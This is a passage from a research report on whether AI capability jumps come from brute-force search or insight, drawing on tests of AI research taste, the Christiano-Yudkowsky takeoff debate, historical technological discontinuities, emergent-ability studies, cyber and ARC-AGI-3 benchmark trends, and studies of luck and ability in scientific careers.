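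Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when asked directly which paper had gathered citations faster. The test's creators set a rough bar for superhuman taste at 0.525, which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored when it could read the introductions and methods sections, which often hint at the results. They concluded that the models' taste wasn't superhuman, but couldn't conclude that it was worse than human because no humans took the test. Citations may also reflect the authors' prestige and computing budget, and all 38 papers reported successes, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can spot an idea that will fail.

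Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and recorded which one had done better in experiments, instead of using citations. Without special training, leading models did no better than guessing. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding older papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

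On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%), and the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). The best expert on each topic would have got 27, so the system's lead over good human judges is slight. More importantly, training on past outcomes raised the model's accuracy from chance to 77%.

In these tests the model only chooses between ideas people had already had. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come up with good ideas themselves. They gave six language models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and measured how well these anticipated the papers people published in 2026. Researchers seldom duplicate one another's work either, so the study used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human baseline. On average the models reached 18%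 of that baseline. They often found the same problems as the human researchers but seldom the same approaches.

Zhong and colleagues also tried brute force, making some sets of proposals up to 17 times larger. The match with human ideas rose only a little before levelling off, as one would expect if many proposals repeated the same few ideas. Because an unusual proposal might still be a good one that people had overlooked, eleven reviewers rated a sample without knowing who had written what. They gave AI proposals 50 out of 100 for expected success and human papers 71. AI proposals that resembled no human paper scored 47.

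But matching human papers is an imperfect measure of taste, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and got the worst ratings from the reviewers. Several of the six models were also small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

The strongest models do much better when they can learn from results as they go. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with 24 experts, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts. Since December 2025, the best models' taste, measured by how much less computing they need to match an expert's score, has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months. So models have mostly become faster at reaching results that an expert would also reach. *TasteVal* also sets the research problem in advance and gives quick feedback. It doesn't test whether a model can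 tell which small-scale successes will still work in a model thousands of times larger, the skill that matters most in the example of the twenty runs.

Tests of how well models choose a research direction give mixed results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while other researchers would have agreed on about 77%. However, the answer key consists of human opinions, and one reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

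Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test of AI models on 129 moments from real research sessions, deliberately picked because the researcher chose badly. Another AI model, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the researcher or the tested model had proposed the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Because of how the moments were picked, the results show that models are improving but not that they choose better than researchers in general.

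### Taste as stored-up experiments

Defenders of search can reply, as they can about Shazeer's layers, that expert judgement comes from trial and error. In *You can't skip exploration*, Oliver Sourbut describes taste as "a learned feel for value of information" that comes from experience of earlier experiments, either a researcher's own or ones they have read or heard about. The researcher whose picks work 10% of the time reached that rate through years of failures.

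But Sourbut doesn't think AI can get all the taste it needs by reading. Taste goes out of date as a field moves on, so a system that learned only from published work would probably stay somewhat behind the frontier. To keep up, it needs to learn from new experiments, and how fast a lab can run them limits how fast the system improves. He thinks longer deliberation without new results soon stops helping.

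Someone who debated this with Sourbut replied that copies of an AI system can pool their experience. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a human expert might see ten of them, while every copy could learn from all 1,000. Sourbut answered that people in the same company or research community also share a good deal. Even so, pooling would favour the developers with the most experimental compute, because they would gain better taste as well as more attempts.

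Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks AI could far surpass human research taste. He estimates that in some fields the very best researchers learn perhaps ten times as much per experiment as those at the 90th percentile, although their brains and experience are almost the same. If such small differences matter so much, human brains are probably far from the limit of research taste. He also describes a possible feedback loop, the "Tastularity", in which an AI system with better taste does better AI research, which improves its taste again. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, taste shoots upwards. One weakness of the argument is that some of the gap between researchers may come from luck or bigger budgets.

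Greenblatt replied that training AI to have very good taste might be somewhat tricky but didn't seem that hard. Developers could have it predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, small and large, and correct it each time. No human could practise on that scale. The AI could then skip experiments whose results it was sure of and run the ones likely to teach it most. He had no strong view on how much this would speed up progress.

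Wen and colleagues' 77% result is some evidence for Greenblatt's proposal, and other groups are working on similar training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains models on feedback from the research community, which teaches them what researchers value rather than what works.

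When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate of the trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability of a runaway improvement driven by taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. They say this result depends on the trend continuing and on their eight tasks resembling research at leading companies.

Greenblatt's method also needs a large stock of relevant experiments. Leading developers have one for language models, but there are no results to learn from for a brain-like algorithm that nobody has built. A system with excellent taste in language-model research might dismiss the first crude version of such an algorithm, as most human experts would.

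## The view that jumps are rare, and the evidence on past jumps

People who think capability jumps are rare worry less that everyone will overlook an important idea until it works. They argue that when many people compete to improve something valuable, somebody will notice the first crude version of an important idea, use it and improve it. Progress then comes in small steps, whether the ideas came from search or insight. Christiano is the best-known defender of this view in AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, is its best-known critic.

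### The argument from competition

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that for most things people want to do, a slightly worse version is easier and almost as good. If many people are trying, somebody will manage the worse version first. He therefore expects very powerful AI to transform the economy before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI. He predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today.

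Three years later he and Yudkowsky debated the essay in writing (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano argued that large gains are easy only where few people have tried. He attributed the jump made by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, to a large laboratory entering a field where a single programmer could write one of the best programs, and he thought the jump was still worth only a few years of progress. He expected companies to be investing trillions of dollars in AI by the time it is about to transform the world, so nobody could gain a lead like that just by making a serious effort.

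Yudkowsky granted that every invention has precursors but denied that they must have much effect. His best example is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it releases 1.001, the reaction grows. After 10,000 rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its starting size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold. An engineer who raised the figure from 0.997 to 0.999 would have made as much progress as one who raised it from 0.999 to 1.001, but the reaction would still die out.

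He made the same point about chimpanzees, which have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have but are nowhere near building even 10% of a space programme. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting animals for their ability to do science, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful and will make early versions as useful as they can. That is a good reason to expect AI progress to be smoother than evolution was. But as Yudkowsky replied, the human case still suggests that a fairly small change to a brain can bring many abilities at once, and AI developers might find such a change too.

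The two also disagreed about whether weaker AI would make enough money to attract those trillions. Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow institutions would limit what it could earn. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is worth little if approval takes years. A dangerous system could then come from a part of the field that had received little investment.

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky took credit for surprises without predicting any. They came closest to a testable disagreement over Codex, OpenAI's newly released model for writing code. Christiano expected its revenue to start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would give at most about $160 million by 2025. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, had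 reached annualized revenue of $1 billion six months after its general release. Christiano was talking about one product, but the market clearly grew much faster than he had in mind. The tools improved over many releases, as he expected.

Christiano thought jumps were rare, but he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

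### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) looked for jumps where they seemed most likely. The researchers collected suggested examples, such as the cotton gin and penicillin, and chose measures for which they could find historical data, which gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas. They measured each advance by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a hundred. Most were not clear breaks with the earlier trend, and only ten events caused a clear break of a hundred years or more.

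| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend | What seems to lie behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Egypt's first colossal stone building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A method already in use on land |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Persistence and fundraising |
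| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | A wish to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design, and perhaps unusual demand |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and a huge budget |
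| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets reached the necessary range |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | A new class of material |

At least one such jump occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* took a separate list of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12, and guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, though it said even four may be too many.

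Rare jumps can still matter. Large, clear jumps accounted for an average of 14% of all progress in AI Impacts' trends. Christiano has similarly guessed that, in computer algorithms, big jumps supply roughly 10% of progress on problems people care about.

### New principles or mere effort

Katja Grace, who led the study, discusses the likely causes of the ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump that depended on insight. Explosives had become about four times more powerful per unit of weight over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were more than two thousand times more powerful by weight than the best of them. Physicists had discovered fission only a few years earlier, and a nuclear bomb was worth a huge investment as soon as anyone knew it was possible. The project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.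 The discovery of fission made the jump possible, but the sudden spending probably helped make it so abrupt.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, also relied on a new principle, but theory didn't lead anyone to it. Physicists took the accepted theory, from 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in a ceramic, which was a surprising material for a superconductor. Others then tried related ceramics, and in 1987 they found one that worked above 90 kelvin. This looks more like search guided by one lucky result than like insight as this report uses the word.

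Several other jumps needed no new principle. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a ship that size was a good idea. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles up, when the highest previous recorded shot was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

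These oddities support Christiano's view, because few people were competing to build the biggest ship or the highest-firing gun. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to what the product is for, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more. The six measures of product performance had two jumps in total, both smaller than a hundred years. We would expect this pattern if competition smooths progress, though six trends are too few to be strong evidence. Grace left open whether insights produce more jumps than known methods do, and ten events are too few to tell.

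AI Impacts also checked two trends in AI. Chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network whose success at recognising images in 2012 set off the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of trend, though the earlier trend covered just two years. But the study's ten-year bar is very high for a field that moves this fast. A lead of one or two years over everyone else would be very important in AI today, and the study wasn't designed to find jumps of that size.

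### Poor first versions

Even a large jump may give some warning. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, AI Impacts, 2022) argues that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed within weeks. The first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic non-stop crash-landed in Ireland, and the first laser was too dim to photograph for publication.

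Improvement then tends to be quick. Fifteen of AI Impacts' trends had a sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of those, a sharp change coincided with a jump. People may therefore have less time after a poor first version than it seems. They also can't count on experts to recognise what is coming, since Korzekwa found that experts usually disagreed about which methods would work until one did. He offers these patterns as impressions and thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

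The atomic bomb is Korzekwa's main exception. Wartime secrecy and scarce materials pushed its designers to solve the practical problems before they tested anything, so the first version was already a usable weapon. When AI Impacts posted his article on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested another possible exception. AI might be more like big ships, where the jump comes from building a much larger version of a known design. Korzekwa agreed that the first version of a dangerous system might not be poor in that case. He doubted this would happen, because dangerous AI capabilities are worth far more than extra height in a building, so people are less likely to leave them unbuilt.

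### How steady progress looks sudden

The jump in transatlantic speed in 1919 came from gradual progress in aircraft. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, a speed that ocean liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft took until 1919 to reach the necessary range of about 1,600 miles, and they kept getting faster in the meantime. The first one to cross averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Missiles followed the same pattern, and Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted their jump.

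AI has a similar threshold on tasks that require many correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step right with probability r, independently of the others, it completes a task of s steps with probability rˢ. With 50 steps, raising r from 90% to 99% raises the chance of success from about 0.5% to about 60%. The next table shows how the chance of success changes as a developer repeatedly halves the error rate per step.

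| Errors per step | 10-step task | 50-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | practically 0% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.625% | 94% | 73% | 29% |

Success becomes common once the error rate per step falls below about one in s, where s is the number of steps. For a 50-step task, that is 2%. If the error rate takes a year to halve, someone who tests only the 50-step task sees no improvement for a year or two and then a rapid rise, even though the model has improved at the same rate throughout. Real models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which makes success more likely, and a developer who teaches a model to do this may produce a faster rise than the table shows.

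### Emergent abilities

This arithmetic was central to a dispute about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks that small models failed almost completely and large ones could do. They called these abilities emergent, since nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. GPT-3, for example, could barely add three-digit numbers until its training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Many people took this to mean that the next model might suddenly acquire almost any ability, including a dangerous one.

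Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from the scoring. The usual score counts an addition as correct only if every digit is, so it behaves like the 50-step column in the table. When they gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. In a large public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. The researchers also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

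Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They agreed that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual gains, but noted that some abilities also appeared suddenly on tasks where the model only had to choose among a few answers.

Later work partly supported both sides. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Shengding Hu and colleagues let small models try each problem repeatedly until they succeeded. This revealed success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect, which the researchers used to closely predict a larger model's coding score before training it. On some tasks, though, improvement sped up more than the usual scaling laws predict. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, reported tasks on which models did no better than chance until their general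 error at predicting text fell below a certain level. This threshold remained even when scores gave partial credit.

Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found a way to predict some capability thresholds. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. They used this to forecast when models without the extra training would acquire it. In the best cases, the forecasts worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so that gives about ten months of warning, and only to someone who already knows which ability to test for.

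So a sudden rise in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. But the practical effect can still be sudden, because completing part of a task is of little use to someone who needs the whole task done. For example, an attack on a computer network that fails at step 49 of 50 may achieve nothing.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026, is a good test of the view that jumps are rare, because several rich companies were competing to build such models. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people who saw no great leap were judging by tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Others relied on older tests on which both models already scored near the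 maximum.

One result shows how hard it is to tell a jump in capability from a small gain that crosses a threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks in which an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps. Mythos Preview completed the whole chain on one network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. AISI didn't report how many steps Mythos Preview completed there on average, so Epoch AI couldn't include this result in its index. If the other models regularly failed near the end, a modest gain in reliability could explain the difference.

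The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging more accurately which flaws are serious.

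The trend was also getting steeper. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months, and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster rate implied, and it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. At the 4.7-month rate, a seven-month lead is a factor of about 2.8 in capability, which matters a great deal to network defenders.

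Epoch AI measured the jump but did not try to explain it. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributed it to a larger model and the time that had passed since earlier models. He thought Mythos was on trend after accounting for both, but that being able to increase model size again was itself effectively a break in the trend. If he is right, the main cause was a bigger training run, which requires neither a new idea nor a lucky experiment.

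Competitors didn't stay behind for long. The programmer Simon Willison noted that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the tests in Epoch AI's index. This fits Christiano's picture of a race in which nobody gets far ahead. But a lead of a few months may be enough for an attacker to do serious damage, and his argument is little reassurance against that.

### ARC-AGI-3

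Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as a set of unfamiliar turn-based environments in which a system has to explore and work out the goal for itself. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, the blogger ddxgz reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 a few weeks after its release. The table lists the leading scores on the test's standard setup from that point on.

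| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 1 to 232 |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1 to 66 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 1 to 12 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 3.8 to 1 |

The November score comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup that month.

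The last column shows each score as odds, which is the score divided by the difference between it and 100%. From spring to September, each new leader's odds were 3.5 to 5.6 times the previous leader's, so on this scale the rise is steep but fairly regular. The scoring also exaggerated early failure. Under the rules at launch, a model that needed ten times as many moves as a person to finish a level got 1% for it, because the test squared the ratio of the person's moves to the model's. Halving the number of wasted moves could therefore almost quadruple a low score.

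Still, the rise from under 1% to 79% in about eight months was extraordinarily fast, and the regular pattern in the odds was visible only afterwards. The rise couldn't count as a robust jump under AI Impacts' rules, because the test was launched in March and there was almost no earlier trend to compare it with. Christiano's argument also allows for fast gains on a new problem that few people have worked on.

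Some of the rise came from how the models were connected to the test. Between moves, the standard setup keeps only the notes that a model chooses to write down, while what ARC Prize calls the provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. News reports often compared that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the standard setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI said that Sol could beat Opus 5's 30.2% when it kept its reasoning. ARC Prize's post on Claude Opus 4.8 mentions that the standard prompt also changed around the start of June to invite models to keep notes, so even the scores in the table don't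 all come from identical conditions.

But better memory can't explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks on the standard setup alone. ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. Many other models stayed near the bottom. Inkling 2 Small, released in November by the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the previous version of the test but 2.55% on this one, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

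Astra didn't win by brute force within the games. With the adapter, it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Its notes recorded objects, rules and planned moves in its own compact shorthand. Once a leading model had worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, which is insight by this report's definition. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it succeeded.

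The public explanations of how OpenAI gave Astra this ability are vague. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which covers most of what an AI developer does. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's earlier lead to stronger logical reasoning, which describes the improvement but doesn't explain its cause. OpenAI may have found a better training method, used much more compute, or trained Astra on large numbers of similar games. If it trained on similar games, Astra may have learned to understand new ones quickly through millions of trials, using the score at the end of each as feedback.

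## Whether scientific breakthroughs follow ability or number of attempts

Human science has a much longer record than AI, so it can help test the first two views. If attempts are enough, the scientists who try most often should have the most breakthroughs. Some scientists should consistently get more from each attempt than others if insight is the limit. Researchers have checked these predictions on very large numbers of careers, usually counting each paper as an attempt and measuring its success by citations.

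### The equal-odds rule

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed the equal-odds rule, which holds that each of a creator's works has about the same chance of being a hit, however many works that person produces. Under this rule, a chemist with 200 papers should have about four times as many hits as one with 50. Simonton's *Select Publication Abstracts* summarises some of his early evidence, from a 1977 study of ten classical composers who tended to produce their major works in the periods when they composed the most.

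The rule doesn't require everyone to be equally good. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write it as

H = ρT + u,

where T is the number of works a person produces, H is the number of hits, ρ is the average hit rate and u is the person's departure from that average. Some scientists publish little and nearly always succeed, while others publish a great deal that hardly anyone cites. The rule only requires that hit rates be unrelated to output, so that prolific people are on average no better or worse per paper. *Strict Equal Odds* (2020) compares this with a stricter version, in which everyone has the same hit rate. Only the strict version would make success depend on nothing except attempts and luck.

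Forthmann and Dumas tested whether citations rise in proportion to papers, using data on 50 American neurosurgeons. The number of papers had a correlation of 0.61 with total citations, and the proportional model predicted the data slightly better than a more flexible straight-line model. Six of the surgeons had far more citations per paper than nearly all the others. But all 50 were eminent, so the sample includes nobody who made many attempts without success.

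The rule holds less well in laboratory tests where people list as many ideas as they can. *Not Quite Equal Odds* reports that the benefit of producing more ideas depends partly on openness to experience, a personality trait.

Simonton explains the rule by saying that scientists combine ideas in new ways and then test the combinations. In *Scientific Creativity* (Simonton, 2021), he scores an idea by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1, for its originality, its usefulness and how little its creator knew beforehand about whether it would be useful. An idea that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 gets 0.32. High scores are rare because one low number makes the whole product low. Scientists can't tell in advance which ideas will score well, so to get more good ideas they have to accept more bad ones. This describes search well, but it can't count as evidence against insight, because the definition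 gives a creativity score of zero to any idea whose creator understood beforehand exactly why it would work.

The theory goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1960 was writing about the ideas people try out and discard in their heads. Simonton applied it to finished works because they are easier to count, but he has also conceded that this stretched the theory too far. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022), he calls the approach misleading and notes that several studies have since challenged the equal-odds rule. Authors discard some ideas before publishing, so even if all papers had equal odds of success, all the ideas their authors considered might not.

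### Where a scientist's best paper falls

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (*Science*, 2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tested the role of luck on a much larger scale, using papers from the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. They counted each paper's citations over its first ten years and identified each physicist's most cited paper. Only 5% of the physicists had a paper with 200 citations or more.

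Most of the physicists published their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their career. To test whether this was because creativity fades with age, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citations among each physicist's papers. The shuffled careers showed the same pattern, so it came from changes in how much the physicists published. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Citations per paper didn't rise before the most cited paper or stay higher after it. The most cited paper was also randomly placed in careers in biology, chemistry, cognitive science, ecology, economics and neuroscience.

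*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found an exception. It followed academics over eleven years of their careers, aligned by the date they got tenure, and the timing of their most cited paper was not random, although it was in every comparison sample, including one of scientists outside universities. Incentives may therefore affect when people do their best work.

Random timing seems to suggest that success is pure luck. Sinatra and colleagues tested that too, with a model in which every paper draws its citations from the same distribution, whoever wrote it. The model reproduced the random timing but not the differences between people. It couldn't explain how the citations of a physicist's best paper rose with the number of papers, or why the top papers came from physicists whose other papers also did well. They then gave each scientist a personal factor, Q, which stays the same throughout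 a career:

citations after ten years = Q × luck.

The model draws the luck for each paper from the same distribution for every scientist, and it fitted the data closely. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the difference in Q between the first and second halves of their careers was within the range expected from chance. Scientists can have lasting differences in Q even though the timing of each one's best paper is random.

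Kaur, Ferrara and colleagues (2014), in *Quality versus quantity in scientific impact*, had used another method to reject pure luck as the explanation for scientific impact. For each of 996,288 authors, they created a thousand artificial "clones" with the same number of papers in the same years and fields, and gave each paper the citations of a randomly chosen real one. They then compared authors with their clones on the h-index, the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each. About 30% of authors beat practically all their clones, and about 22.5% lost to practically all of them. Few authors would have done either if output and luck explained everything.

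### How many attempts ability is worth

Sinatra and colleagues estimate that luck varies more than Q. A paper with one standard deviation of good luck gets about 2.6 times the typical number of citations, while a physicist one standard deviation above average in Q gets about 1.6 times as many on every paper.

These estimates also imply how many more attempts it takes to make up for lower ability. The best of 100 papers by a physicist one standard deviation above average in Q should get about as many citations as the best of 420 by an average physicist. To match a physicist two standard deviations above average, an average physicist would need about 2,100 papers, and to match one three standard deviations above, about 13,000. Hardly anyone publishes even 420, so a human scientist can make up for only a small gap in Q by publishing more.

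Sinatra and colleagues conclude that publishing more does little for a scientist with a low Q. In their example, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to get one with 30 citations, and writing twice as many papers adds only seven citations to the best one. For a physicist with a Q of 10, the best of 100 papers gets about 250 citations, and writing twice as many adds more than 50. Both increases are a little over a fifth, though, and the abler physicist gains more citations because the starting number is much higher.

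### What Q measures

Sinatra and colleagues didn't know where Q comes from. It could reflect skill, education, a good university or the size of a person's field, and their sample left out everyone who had quit science early. Q could also reflect research taste. In the model, everyone picks projects at random from the same pool, but a scientist who regularly picked better projects would get more citations on most papers, which would raise their calculated Q. So we would expect lasting differences in Q if insight mattered, but those differences don't prove that it does.

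Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the same model to more than four million people in 28 fields of film, music, books and science. Luck varied more than Q in every field. It accounted for 50.7% of the variation in classical music and hip-hop, 51.7% in theoretical computer science and 55.5% in astronomy and space science. Luck's share for physicists was about 82% by Sinatra and colleagues' figures, probably because physicists with careers of at least 20 years are more alike than authors in general. In both studies, luck means everything that Q doesn't explain, including the topic of a work and when it appeared.

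For films, Janosov and colleagues measured success by the number of ratings on IMDb. By that measure, Christopher Nolan has a Q of 1,719, while Michael Curtiz, who made *Casablanca* and died in 1962, has a Q of 4.8. Mikhail Simkin objected in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (Simkin, 2020) that such figures measure fame. The number of ratings a book has on Goodreads is almost unrelated to how highly readers rate it, with a correlation of 0.022. For films, the correlation with critics' ratings was about 0.15. Simkin also reanalysed the data on physicists and found a correlation of only 0.19 between having a very high Q and winning a Nobel Prize. He concluded that if Q is an ability, it is probably closer to marketing than to producing better work.

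The correlation of 0.19 makes Q look less informative than it is. Simkin estimated that 25 of about 2,915 physicists in the sample had won the prize. Five of them were among the 25 physicists with the highest Q, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance, and all 25 were in roughly the top quarter. Because the prize is so rare, the correlation can be low even if physicists with a high Q are over twenty times as likely to win. Fame could still explain part of the link, since a famous physicist may find it easier to get both citations and prizes.

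*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) then showed that differences like those in Q could arise without differences in talent. Simkin simulated 1,000 equally able scientists with 25 papers each. They mostly copied references from earlier papers, and were more likely to copy a reference if its author already had many citations. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers, which would happen in about 0.2% of runs if citations were purely random. Simkin also argued that Sinatra and colleagues had miscalculated one of their comparisons, which made the pure-luck model look worse than it was.

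Real scientists do copy references. One made-up paper, which a publisher had used as a formatting example for references, got 400 citations. Simkin also found that only 22 of 60 winners of the Fields Medal, a top honour in mathematics, were on a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was missing. Citations still carry some information about quality, since 27% of winners of the Abel Prize, another top mathematics award, were on the list, compared with under 1% of mathematicians in general.

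Citations are a weak measure of breakthroughs. *Counting publications and citations* (2013) uses a simple model to show that random influences on citations can systematically distort comparisons, so having more highly cited papers doesn't always mean having had more scientific impact. A ten-year count also misses work that is recognised late, such as Gregor Mendel's experiments on heredity, which he published in 1866 and biologists largely ignored until 1900. And a useful method can collect thousands of citations without being a breakthrough.

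### Hot streaks

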